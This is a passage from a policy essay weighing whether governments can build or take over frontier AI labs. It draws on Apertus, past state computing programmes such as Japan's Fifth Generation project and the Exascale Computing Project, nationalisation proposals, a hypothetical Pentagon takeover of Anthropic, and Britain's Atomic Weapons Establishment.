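This is still an imperfect test. The laboratories have other duties, including basic research and building shared tools, and may never have had as much compute as Alibaba. State funds have also invested in Z.ai and other companies, so the private sector's success is partly a result of public policy. The laboratories may also have contributed to that success by training people who then left to start companies, though that would not help a government that wanted to own the best model.

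### Why governments build models anyway

If private models are better, a government needs a reason other than quality to train its own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several. A foreign supplier operates under another country's laws, may see sensitive data and can change its product or its terms. Commercial models also tend to be weaker in languages with little text online. A government that trains its own model chooses the model's data and values, and gains people who understand the technology.

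Lu and colleagues describe options ranging from paying for each use of a company's model, which is the quickest, to training one from scratch, which gives the most control and costs by far the most. In between, a government can license a private copy or adapt an open model. They consider adapting an open model far cheaper than training from scratch, and they expect most governments to use a mixture. They present their framework as neutral, but some of them work on Apertus or SEA-LION and so have reason to take building seriously.

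At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, roughly what a cloud company might charge, the 70B Apertus run would have cost $12 million to $18 million, and the full 10 million chip-hours $20 million to $30 million, excluding salaries. Almost any rich country could therefore afford a modest public model.

Apertus still depended partly on outside companies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 to grade its answers on controversial topics, and both versions of Apertus were trained on Nvidia chips.

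Governments with these motives don't need a model that matches Claude or GPT. A hospital that can't send records abroad may prefer a weaker model it can run itself. But it could run Gemma or Qwen on its own computers, and both are better than Apertus at most tasks. Apertus's remaining advantages are its open data, its respect for opt-outs and its languages.

### Did countries with better digital services train better models?

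The countries with the best digital services have mostly not produced the best public AI models, which suggests that IT records are a poor guide to success in AI. Denmark, Estonia and Singapore led the United Nations' 2024 ranking of digital government. Singapore adapts other developers' models, and neither Denmark nor Estonia is known to have trained anything on the scale of Apertus. Switzerland, which trained Apertus, ranked outside the top 20. Its voters rejected a national electronic identity scheme in 2021 and narrowly accepted a new one in 2025.

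Other cases fit the prediction better. Saudi Arabia was sixth in the ranking, and its ALLaM was one of the better small models. The United Arab Emirates was 11th and produced Falcon and K2. But both countries also have a lot of money and a strong wish to be known for AI, which could explain both the good websites and the good models.

These cases are weak evidence either way. Suppose researchers scored six countries on both abilities and found a correlation of 0.6. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to nearly perfect. The countries that chose to train models are also not a random sample. Denmark may not have tried to build one, and we can't infer from that whether it could.

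Differences between public bodies within a country weaken the prediction just as much. A supercomputing centre and two of Europe's best technical universities made Apertus, and the Swiss agencies that build public websites had no part in it. The centre's and universities' own records were surely a better guide to whether they could train a model than the agencies' records were.

### The distance to the frontier

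Apertus used a lot of compute for a university project but little by the standards of the leading companies. Those companies rarely publish compute figures for their newest models, but Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, imply a training run of 86 million to 396 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their nominal speed, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 20 to 90 times as many as Apertus 70B took. At the speed it reached when training Apertus, all of Alps would need at least 14 months for the lower figure and more than five years for the higher one.

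No public body is known to have trained a model from scratch with that much compute. None has kept a general model at the frontier or run the thousands of experiments that the leading companies use to find new methods. Falcon briefly led, but only among open models.

Public teams in Switzerland and Shanghai have trained models of around 8 billion parameters that roughly matched private models of that size on at least some tests. A university in Abu Dhabi did the same at 70 billion parameters on several tests. Swiss public engineers also kept thousands of chips working together for months and fixed faults deep in their suppliers' software. The Swiss result suggests that a public lab's first large model is likely to disappoint if the government pays for the final run but not for enough experiments before it.

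## What did earlier state programmes in computing research achieve?

Most public AI models are only a few years old, which is too new to show how a state research programme fares over a decade. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme, the US Exascale Computing Project and Britain's Alan Turing Institute are old enough to show this, and all four are closer to AI research than any public website is.

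### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason with human knowledge. It also wanted to counter the criticism that Japan only copied foreign technology. The ministry and the country's computer makers founded a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which the companies staffed. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. The funding was half of what CMS had committed to HealthCare.gov by March 2014, before adjusting for inflation.

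ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows from them. Most programming languages instead require the programmer to write out the steps the computer should follow. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yui's father and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, a logic program can deduce that Aiko is Yui's grandmother. ICOT's researchers expected that a machine making huge numbers of such deductions at once could act intelligently. They built several of these machines, some with many processors working in parallel, and the software to run on them.

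ICOT delivered much of what it had planned, but few people wanted the results, because ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that there was little reason to buy a specialised one. A more basic problem was that experts can't write down most of what they know as rules. The AI systems that eventually succeeded learn from data instead.

Foreign researchers who evaluated the project in 1992 judged it more favourably. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could guide the design of hardware and software together, and for its enormous gains from parallel computing. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven) rated the plan itself as the most valuable part. To produce it, Japan's leading experts had gathered information from around the world and agreed on a view of the future.

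The praise for parallel computing has proved justified, since every frontier lab now trains models on thousands of chips at once. The praise for the plan has held up poorly, because consensus gets a country's experts working on one approach, which wastes much of their effort if the approach is wrong. Some of the evaluators also had ties to the project. Tick (1992), for example, disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* having spent a year at ICOT on a visitor's grant.

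The New York Times called the project "Japan's Lost Generation" in June 1992. According to a summary by Watkins, the newspaper still counted it as a benefit that hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers had been trained. It also described a similar mistake in television, where Japan had spent two decades on an analogue high-definition system that was reaching the market just as engineers expected digital technology to replace it.

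### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Japanese project alarmed the US government. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion to develop machine intelligence. DARPA paid many companies and universities to work on chips, computer designs and AI software. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists three military applications: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

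These applications were partly a way to raise money. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted it to fund computing researchers, according to the standard history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that a "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how he therefore promised specific military uses by specific dates, although he apparently understood how uncertain the research was.

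DARPA's Strategic Computing programme produced some useful technology, though not machine intelligence. Its experimental vehicle could follow roads, and related work at Carnegie Mellon University helped lay the foundations for self-driving cars. The military used the programme's planning software to organise transport in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, buying expensive computers for AI researchers had much more mixed results than MOSIS, a DARPA service that made experimental chips cheaply.

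Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. A rough calculation supports this for machine intelligence. In June 1993 the fastest computer, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, performed about 60 billion operations per second. At that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model would have taken more than three million years, so DARPA could have failed even if it had chosen the right method in 1983.

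Another reviewer, Bowen, wonders in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* what would have happened if DARPA had put the money into networking, since Tim Berners-Lee created the web with almost no funding. This somewhat understates the state's role, because the web runs on the internet, whose basic protocols Kahn helped design at DARPA in the 1970s, and Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments.

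The programme also benefited from its breadth. Most of its AI software relied on hand-written rules, but it also helped fund an early example of the approach that replaced them, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained to steer a van in 1989.

### The Exascale Computing Project, 2016 to 2024

The Department of Energy needed software for its exascale supercomputers, such as Frontier and Aurora. Most scientific programs had been written for ordinary processors, but the new machines got most of their speed from graphics chips. About 1,000 people at national laboratories, universities and companies adapted about two dozen applications and about 70 libraries and tools.

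The project had formal targets from the start of its main phase. Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, gives these results as of February 2024:

| Target | Needed to pass | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 applications performing at least 50 times better | 6 | 9 |
| 10 other science and energy applications solving a set problem | 5 | 7 |
| 4 nuclear security applications solving a set problem | 2 | 3 |
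| Points for getting software products to work together, out of 68 | 34 | 55 |
| Milestones for hardware suppliers, out of 267 | 214 | 267 |

The project could pass by meeting about half of each target, except for the suppliers' milestones. This is reasonable in research, where some attempts should fail, but it makes Diachin's claim of "far exceeding expectations" less impressive. Better hardware also explains much of the 50-fold improvement, because Frontier is nearly 70 times as fast as Titan, Oak Ridge's main machine when the project began. Still, programs that could not use the graphics chips would have gained very little.

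The total approved cost was $1.812 billion, including a reserve, and in early 2024 the project was about $30 million under budget. The managers used earned-value management, which gives each piece of work a budget and credits the project with that amount when the work is done. Dividing the credits by actual spending gave 1.02, so the completed work had cost slightly less than planned. Dividing the credits by the amount scheduled to be earned by then gave 1.00, so the project was on time.

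These figures slightly overstate how well the project performed. The department set the baseline in June 2019, three years after the project began, so the figures exclude any earlier growth in cost. Managers then made 366 formal changes with a net value of $107.3 million. If all of that money came from the reserve, final spending was about 2% below the revised work budget but 5% above the original one. Two of the changes each extended the project by three months because the supercomputers were late. The schedule measure counts work that met the extended plan as on time.

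Even so, finishing six months late and close to the estimated cost is an excellent result for a $1.8 billion public software project. Diachin considers the frequent changes crucial. Kothe (2025), who directed the project before Diachin, also credits stable funding and leaders' freedom to change what the project would deliver. Heroux (2024), in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools*, found that formal tracking helped managers spot staffing problems and redirect or end misaligned work. All three helped lead the project, so they had reason to present it well, but a formal completion review in April 2024 also found that the project had met its targets.

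The formal methods also had drawbacks. Technical teams found the paperwork heavy at first, and verifying one application's result took between four and 13 weeks. Diachin admits that absorbing existing research programmes shifted them towards short-term goals. The department also had no coordinated plan for what came next, so the project lost some key people. Only about half of the application teams kept at least half of their funding.

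This is the best evidence in the four cases that a government can manage a large body of difficult software. It is weaker evidence about exploratory research, because the managers knew which programs they needed and which machines those programs had to run on.

### The Alan Turing Institute, 2015 to 2026

In 2014 the British government announced £42 million over five years for a national data science institute. EPSRC, the research council responsible, set it up as a joint venture with Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. The government added AI to the institute's duties in 2017.

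The most detailed criticism is in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay that draws on interviews with insiders, funders and civil servants, most of them anonymous. Academics often spent only a couple of days a week at the institute and kept their main posts elsewhere. In 2019 the founding universities put £5 million into the institute and received £9.8 million in grants from it. Some of the work, such as improving game recommendations for Samsung, had little to do with a national mission.

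The essay also claims that the institute published nothing about language models until early 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous. This is too strong, because Turing researchers helped create a 2021 test of how well language models detect hate speech. But the institute's leaders gave the technology little attention. The Alan Turing Institute's 66-page strategy, *Turing 2.0* (March 2023), refers to large language models only once by the essay's count, in a short paragraph that calls them "increasingly pervasive".

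The institute's senior researchers replied that language models had surprised the whole world. Many people were surprised, but British newspapers had reported in 2019 that OpenAI was delaying the release of GPT-2. In June 2023 the former politicians Tony Blair and William Hague wanted to wind the institute down. They concluded that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", as Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* reported.

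The independent panel behind EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) was more favourable. It found strong evidence of high-quality research and recommended five more years of funding, subject to four conditions on governance, strategy, implementation and finances. However, it heard disagreement about the institute's purpose and concluded that financial oversight could not give assurance about how all the public money was spent.

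In spring 2025 the Alan Turing Institute had 101 initiatives and planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of them, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. Its 2024 funding settlement of £100 million over five years, divided equally, would give each initiative about £200,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three researchers. The institute had other income, but it had clearly spread its resources thinly across its initiatives.

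That July, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute to push it towards defence work (BBC, *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*). The institute agreed in August. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on September 4 after unrest over job cuts, and Kyle lost the science post in a reshuffle the same month (Times Higher Education, *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides by an insider, blames the exclusive and fragmented way the institute began and government pressure on its independence.

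A further review in April 2026 found clear scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* from UKRI, EPSRC's parent body. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that by November 30 the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money.

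The Alan Turing Institute has also turned to language models. Its new chief executive, George Williamson, argues that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off access to theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*). In October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the institute advertised for someone to lead the work (The Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). The salary is £96,000 to £115,000, well below the top pay at the AI Security Institute.

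### Wrong direction as a form of failure

These research programmes seem to have failed mainly because they chose the wrong direction or pursued too many, whereas government IT projects typically fail for other reasons.

| Programme | Delivered what it planned? | Chose a good direction? | Problems also common in government IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Largely | No, apart from parallel computing | None that stand out |
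| Strategic Computing | Partly | Yes in part, but too early | Promises with dates attached to win funding |
| Exascale | Yes | Yes, with the goal known in advance | Delays outside its control, paperwork |
| Turing Institute | Hard to say, since its goals were vague | Late to language models | Weak governance and financial oversight |

The Fifth Generation project fits this interpretation best. Its managers could have met every deadline and still built machines that nobody needed. A wrong direction in research can take years to recognise, unlike the failure of HealthCare.gov, which was obvious on launch day.

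The other cases are less clear-cut. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme misjudged what was possible, and it also failed to deliver the machine intelligence DARPA had promised. The Turing Institute had trouble with ordinary delivery too. According to a former government insider cited in the essay, it took 18 months over an analysis for the Covid response that a competent team could have finished in one month. This is one person's account, but it describes a familiar kind of failure.

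Research programmes may also appear to deliver well because their goals are vague. Nobody can easily show that an institute failed to collaborate or attract talent. If the Turing Institute had promised a working language model by 2022, its record would look more like that of a failed IT project.

IT projects can also go in the wrong direction. The Department of Veterans Affairs got a health records system that ran but did not meet hospitals' needs. But an agency can usually find out what its users need by asking them and testing early versions, whereas nobody in 1982 could have told ICOT which approach to AI would work.

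The research cases therefore show that a state-run AI lab would face the risks that the IT record measures, plus one that it hardly measures, the risk of pursuing the wrong technical goal. Formal targets and careful tracking helped the exascale managers a great deal. At ICOT they would have made the work more efficient, but ICOT would still have built the wrong machine.

### Do private labs make the same mistakes?

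Private organisations backed some of the same approaches as state programmes. In the 1980s several American companies sold computers designed for AI programs, but lost their market to ordinary workstations, which also undercut ICOT's machines. One of these companies, Lisp Machines Inc., went bankrupt in 1987. In 1984 MCC, a consortium of American technology companies, started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules. A private company took over Cyc in the 1990s and continued it for decades, so private owners don't always drop an unfashionable approach quickly.

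Newer labs have also backed the wrong research. OpenAI spent its early years partly on robots and video games. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team, and its language models looked much more promising. OpenAI changed course faster than Japan did, but governments can change course too. From 1987 a new manager at DARPA cut the AI part of Strategic Computing and moved towards parallel computing.

The private sector's advantage may come mostly from having many labs, since these examples don't show that one private lab chooses better than one public programme. Suppose five approaches look equally good and only one will work. A single programme that picks one has a 20% chance of being right. If ten labs choose independently, each still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The other labs can then copy the winner or lose their staff to it.

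Real labs watch each other and often choose the same approach. If ten labs make only two independent choices between them, the chance falls to 36%. A government can also fund competing approaches within one programme, as the United States did when the Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of making material for a bomb. But officials then have to keep paying for approaches that look worse, and an auditor may call that duplication.

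A state-run AI lab that competes with private labs gives the country one more attempt. If it chooses badly, the government loses money and time, but the country still has the other labs. If a single national project replaced them, a bad choice would leave the country with no other lab to rely on, even if the project's managers were just as good.

### What a fair sample would need

Advocates of public research tend to cite the internet, and critics cite the Fifth Generation project. People remember both because their results were extreme. Books and newspapers rarely cover programmes with middling results, so the well-known cases are weak evidence of how often state research succeeds.

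The four programmes here have the same problem. Three of them had some trouble with direction, if Strategic Computing's bad timing counts. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of programmes with such trouble would run from about 19% to 99%.

A fairer sample would draw on budget records to include every large computing research programme that governments approved in a given period. For the 1980s, that would mean Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT as well as the Japanese and American programmes. Researchers would record each programme's goals before looking at its results, and use assessors who had never worked for it or applied to it for funding.

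The sample would also need private projects of similar size and ambition, including those that companies quietly abandoned. Surviving AI labs are a poor comparison because that group leaves out nearly everyone who chose wrongly. If 50% of private projects and 30% of public ones succeeded, researchers would need about 93 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There have probably been fewer large state programmes in computing research than that.

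Counting successes would still miss part of the value, because a single success on the scale of the internet can outweigh many failures. Researchers would also have to compare total benefits, judged at a fixed interval after each programme began. The length of that interval matters a lot, because views of a programme can change. Strategic Computing's work on driverless vehicles now looks like one of its main achievements, but ten years after the programme started it seemed a minor gain after a missed goal.

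## Does taking over a working lab differ from building one?

The government IT delivery record covers systems that governments commissioned, and a state that founded a new AI lab would be commissioning one too. Nationalisation could instead give the state a lab that already works, with trained models, chips, software and experienced staff. The state would have to keep intact an organisation that others had built, but it would not have to learn how to train a large model, which the Swiss struggled to do with Apertus.

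Taking over an AI lab is harder than taking over a power station, which keeps producing electricity if its new owner changes nothing. At the pace METR measured, a year from now today's leading model will have only a tenth of the best model's time horizon. Even if a takeover only halved a lab's rate of progress, after 14 months the lab would be seven months behind a rival that had started level. Hallard estimated that China was roughly that far behind the American leaders.

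### Who controls what

Nationalisation can mean anything from buying some shares in a lab to turning it into a government office. Control is usually divided as follows, though the details depend on the law or contract.

| Form | Who hires | Who sets pay | Who buys chips | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | The company | The company | The company | The company, unless the state's shares carry votes or board seats |
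| Direction by contract | The company | The company | The company, sometimes with government priority | The government for the contracted work, the company for the rest |
| Contractor-operated national laboratory | The contractor | The contractor, within limits the government approves | The contractor's staff, with public money | The government sets the mission, and the laboratory plans much of the work |
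| State-owned company | The company | Its board, within limits the state sets | The company | Its board, under a mandate from the state |
| Government department | The department | Civil service rules | Government buyers | Ministers and officials |

A state-owned body can have much more freedom than a department. RUSI's *No Go for GOCO*, an article from a British defence think tank, compares two kinds of public body. An executive agency is legally part of a ministry, which employs its staff as civil servants and sets its policy. A non-departmental public body is a separate legal entity whose staff are not civil servants. Ministers set its overall strategy but have less control over its daily spending. An AI lab taken over as a non-departmental public body could probably keep more of its old pay and working methods.

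### Where the main proposals fit

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a weak version of this, in which the state would hold non-voting shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). A fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold them, because a government might otherwise hesitate to investigate a company it partly owned. Such a stake would hardly affect research and would give the state almost no say in it.

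In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would gradually gain control of AI companies, a process they called soft nationalisation. It would use a mixture of contracts, security clearances, board seats, limits on chips and approval of large training runs, and take full ownership only as a last resort. Most of these measures direct a company by contract or regulation, so the company would still hire the staff and set their pay.

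The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalisation has already begun. Its best example is from June 2026, when the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around the model's safeguards. Officials limited the use of a finished model without owning any of the company.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the bolder prediction that there would be a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees. He suggests a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the state, which he compares to the Pentagon's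 relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This arrangement is somewhere between direction by contract and a contractor-operated laboratory.

Aschenbrenner wants government involvement because he thinks companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies and shouldn't command what could become a decisive weapon. He does not claim that the state would run AI research more efficiently, and he admits he is not confident that the project would handle safety competently. Merging the labs would also replace their separate choices of research direction with a single one.

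Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers having Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Researchers could still propose what they liked, but the board could veto the most important experiments.

Schneier and Sanders would go furthest, but only if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. They would split each company in two. The research side would become a public body similar to a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would become a utility, like a water or electricity supplier, under local or regional ownership. They would match pay to the civil service, and staff who found it too low could leave.

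Schneier and Sanders's plan combines a national laboratory with a utility, and the two don't fit together well. American national laboratories can compete for scientists partly because their contractors hire outside the civil service. Separating the laboratory from the utility could slow research, because the researchers would have to negotiate for chips with a utility that had its own customers to serve. But the plan would take effect only after a market collapse, when rival employers might be paying much less.

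### Hallard's takeover scenario

In a thought experiment with invented details, Hallard describes how a government might wreck a lab while trying to control it. The Pentagon first obtains one of Anthropic's existing models on its own terms, but the model is out of date within months. The Pentagon then gets the latest model, which refuses tasks that could be part of automated killing or domestic surveillance. After a legal fight, the government forces Anthropic to train a version without the refusals. The damage then spreads in five steps.

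At first the work slows down. People stop working late, communicate more formally and spend time documenting decisions to protect themselves. The version the Pentagon wants takes twice as long as normal. This step is conjecture, though plausible, since nobody can order a researcher to be enthusiastic. Hallard gives no measurements, and outsiders would struggle to make any.

Three or four important people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, so researchers do resign on principle, but that case doesn't show how many would resign over a government order. Because California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, researchers who leave can join a rival immediately.

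The departures force Anthropic to reorganise. New managers have to learn fragile systems that their predecessors understood best, which also delays teams that had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Some disruption is almost certain when senior people leave, but its size is a guess.

Next, investors become nervous. Hallard says frontier labs are worth around 25 times their revenue and have signed huge compute contracts assuming they can keep raising money. If investors fear a seizure, the shares fall and the lab can't pay for its compute. The government then guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Staff now need security clearances, which makes it harder for teams to talk to each other.

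Hallard thinks the threat of government control is enough to start driving investors away, but events in 2026 count against this. The government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Schneier and Sanders recount that the company still filed to go public in June, amid talk of a trillion-dollar valuation. Its models also stayed among the best in the world. However, the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, so investors could react much worse to a real takeover.

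Finally, customers leave for rivals with better models and fewer political problems, and the lab loses revenue and the feedback it uses for training. A lab that fell a year behind would probably lose much of its business, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models. Whether political risk alone would drive customers away is conjecture.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance of happening. But a government could lose the lead without most of these steps, because a long slowdown would be enough.

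### Would the researchers stay?

Many might stay because they believed in the work. Hallard says a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars, so they care less about pay than about the mission and interesting problems. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited good people for a fraction of what companies pay, and Aschenbrenner expects researchers to join his project out of duty. But people who work for a cause can also resign over it, especially if they are rich enough to afford to. If staff joined a lab to make AI safe, more of them might leave over an order to remove safeguards than over a pay cut.

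American researchers could move abroad, retire or change fields even if the government took over every lab and left them no other to join. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president control chip distribution so tightly that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute this. Researchers who stayed out of necessity might not work very hard. A secret project would also exclude some willing people, because frontier labs employ many foreigners who might not get a clearance.

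If the state took over every lab, officials would also have no domestic rivals to compare its models with, so they might not notice a slowdown until foreign labs had caught up.

A lab that copes well with ordinary turnover can still fail after a wave of resignations if few people understand each part of its work. In an invented example, a lab has 20 vital systems, and only two people fully understand each one. If each person has an 8% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, there is a 12% chance that at least one system loses both its experts. If each person's chance of leaving is 30%, this rises to 85%.

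Hallard himself raises a strong objection to the whole scenario, which is that labs are trying to automate their own research. Coercing a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break it, but a lab in which 15 executives direct mostly automated work would be more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to deal with. A government that waits might gain control much more easily. But AI now helps more with engineering than with research judgement, so the most valuable researchers may keep their bargaining power for some time.

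### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

In 2021, Britain took back control of a working technical laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence owned the sites, but contractors had run them since 1993, according to the ministry's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement*. The last contractor was a consortium led by the American arms company Lockheed Martin.

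The contractor model had not worked well, but the National Audit Office blamed poor management by the ministry. Its *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) examined three building projects, including a warhead assembly plant at AWE. Building's *National Audit Office takes ministry to task over huge overruns* reported that their expected cost had grown from £1.2 billion to £2.5 billion, an overrun ratio of about 2.1, and that they were between nearly two and six years late. A change of owner would not fix the ministry's shortage of nuclear expertise. RUSI's article warned that the ministry had lost much of its own expertise and relied on staff borrowed from AWE.

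On July 1, 2021, AWE became a non-departmental public body. The same company still employed the staff and held the nuclear licences, and its chief executive stayed. Even so, the staff union Prospect complained in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) that AWE had failed to engage with its workforce. Managers also paused some internal reforms to get through the transfer. This mildly supports Hallard's view that a takeover uses up managers' attention.

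The figures below come from AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts 31 March 2022* (2023) and AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts 31 March 2025* (2026):

| | 2020 | January 2021 to March 2022 | April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff (full-time equivalent) | 5,966 | 6,252 | 8,854 |
| Staff leaving per year | Not given | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Revenue | £984 million | £1,426 million (15 months) | £2,149 million |
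| Highest pay of any employee | £1.2 million | £755,000 | £477,000 |

AWE had no mass departure of staff. Its leaving rate had been rising since April 2021, three months before the transfer, but many British employers were also losing more staff at the time as the job market recovered from the pandemic. The rate later fell, even though the highest pay had dropped by 60%. AWE is exempt from the civil service's pay limits, so it can negotiate its own pay deals with the unions.

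Public ownership does not explain most of the growth. In February 2020, before the takeover, the government announced a replacement warhead, and AWE needed more people and buildings to make it. Nearly all of AWE's revenue comes from the ministry to cover its costs, so higher revenue means AWE spent more, not that it became more productive. Staff are also more likely to stay at an organisation whose budget is doubling.

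The results for output are mixed. In 2024–25 AWE completed 94% of its planned milestones, up from 85% the year before. The nuclear regulator ended the extra scrutiny of its main site that had begun in 2013. But AWE met only 63% of its priority orders, against a target of 85%, largely because of problems in old buildings. Its ten most critical pieces of equipment were available 62% of the time. AWE changed its performance measures after the takeover, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the two owners.

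The accounts were worse. The National Audit Office qualified its opinion on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts partly because of missing records for AWE building projects, which the accounts valued at £6.13 billion, as the UK Defence Journal reported. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, published *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026) and called the failure "completely unacceptable", according to the UK Defence Journal. AWE had misclassified some of the spending as far back as 2007, so the problem began under the contractor, and nearly four years of public ownership had not fixed it.

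### Other laboratories that changed hands

In January 2015 the British government took over the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The outsourcing firm Serco had run the laboratory since 1995. Its work continued under public ownership, with two universities as partners. This is weak evidence that a transfer can go smoothly, because no known independent audit has compared the laboratory's staff turnover, costs and research before and after.

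The American cases are changes of contractor, not nationalisations. The University of California had run the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore alone since they were founded. In 2006 and 2007 the government handed them to two partnerships between the university and private companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel. It hoped to improve security and management after a series of scandals at Los Alamos.

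The change raised the maximum annual fee at Los Alamos from less than $10 million to nearly $80 million. In 2008 Livermore cut hundreds of permanent jobs, partly because the new contract had raised its costs and partly because its budget was tight. Management did not clearly improve. Los Alamos packed a drum of radioactive waste incorrectly, and in 2014 it burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico. The partnership running Los Alamos later lost the contract.

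The change of contractors does not seem to have damaged the weapons laboratories' science. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the laboratories in 2012 and 2013. It found that trust between them and NNSA, the agency that oversees them, had broken down, but it did not attribute this mainly to the new contractors. It judged the science and engineering to be sound. But damage to research can take many years to appear, so a review six years after the change could have missed some of it.

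### How far these laboratories resemble an AI lab

Weapons laboratories, like AI labs, depend on tacit knowledge, do highly technical work and have to keep secrets. Their experience suggests that a state can change who runs such a lab without losing most of its experts, at least if the same people keep doing the same work.

They are a poor test of Hallard's later steps, because AWE had no private investors funding its research and hardly any customers apart from the ministry. Its staff had also joined to build weapons for the government, so their mission stayed the same when the owner changed. A change of owner might change the mission for an AI researcher who joined a private company to keep powerful technology out of military hands.

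Competition differs even more. AWE is Britain's only nuclear weapons laboratory, so its specialists can't leave for a British rival. It also spent a generation maintaining a single type of warhead. Few outsiders would notice if a transfer delayed such work by six months, but an AI lab could lose its place at the frontier in that time.

AWE's experience is therefore most encouraging for a takeover that keeps the existing company, its managers and its freedom to set pay. Schneier and Sanders would change all three by turning the labs into public agencies, splitting them up and tying pay to the civil service.

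## Which lessons from government IT carry over, and which mislead?

Even if a government took over a lab and kept its managers and pay, it would have to decide how the lab buys chips, where its money comes from and who can overrule its plans. Governments have made similar choices for IT projects for decades, often badly. An IT failure is a useful warning for a state-run AI lab only if its cause would also affect the lab, rather than being specific to benefits websites or tax systems.

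### Purchasing rules and bid protests

When a US agency makes a large purchase, it generally has to publish its requirements, invite bids and judge them by the criteria it announced. A losing bidder can sue or protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and a timely GAO protest usually halts the contract until GAO decides. These rules protect against favouritism, but they also let a losing bidder delay the purchase.

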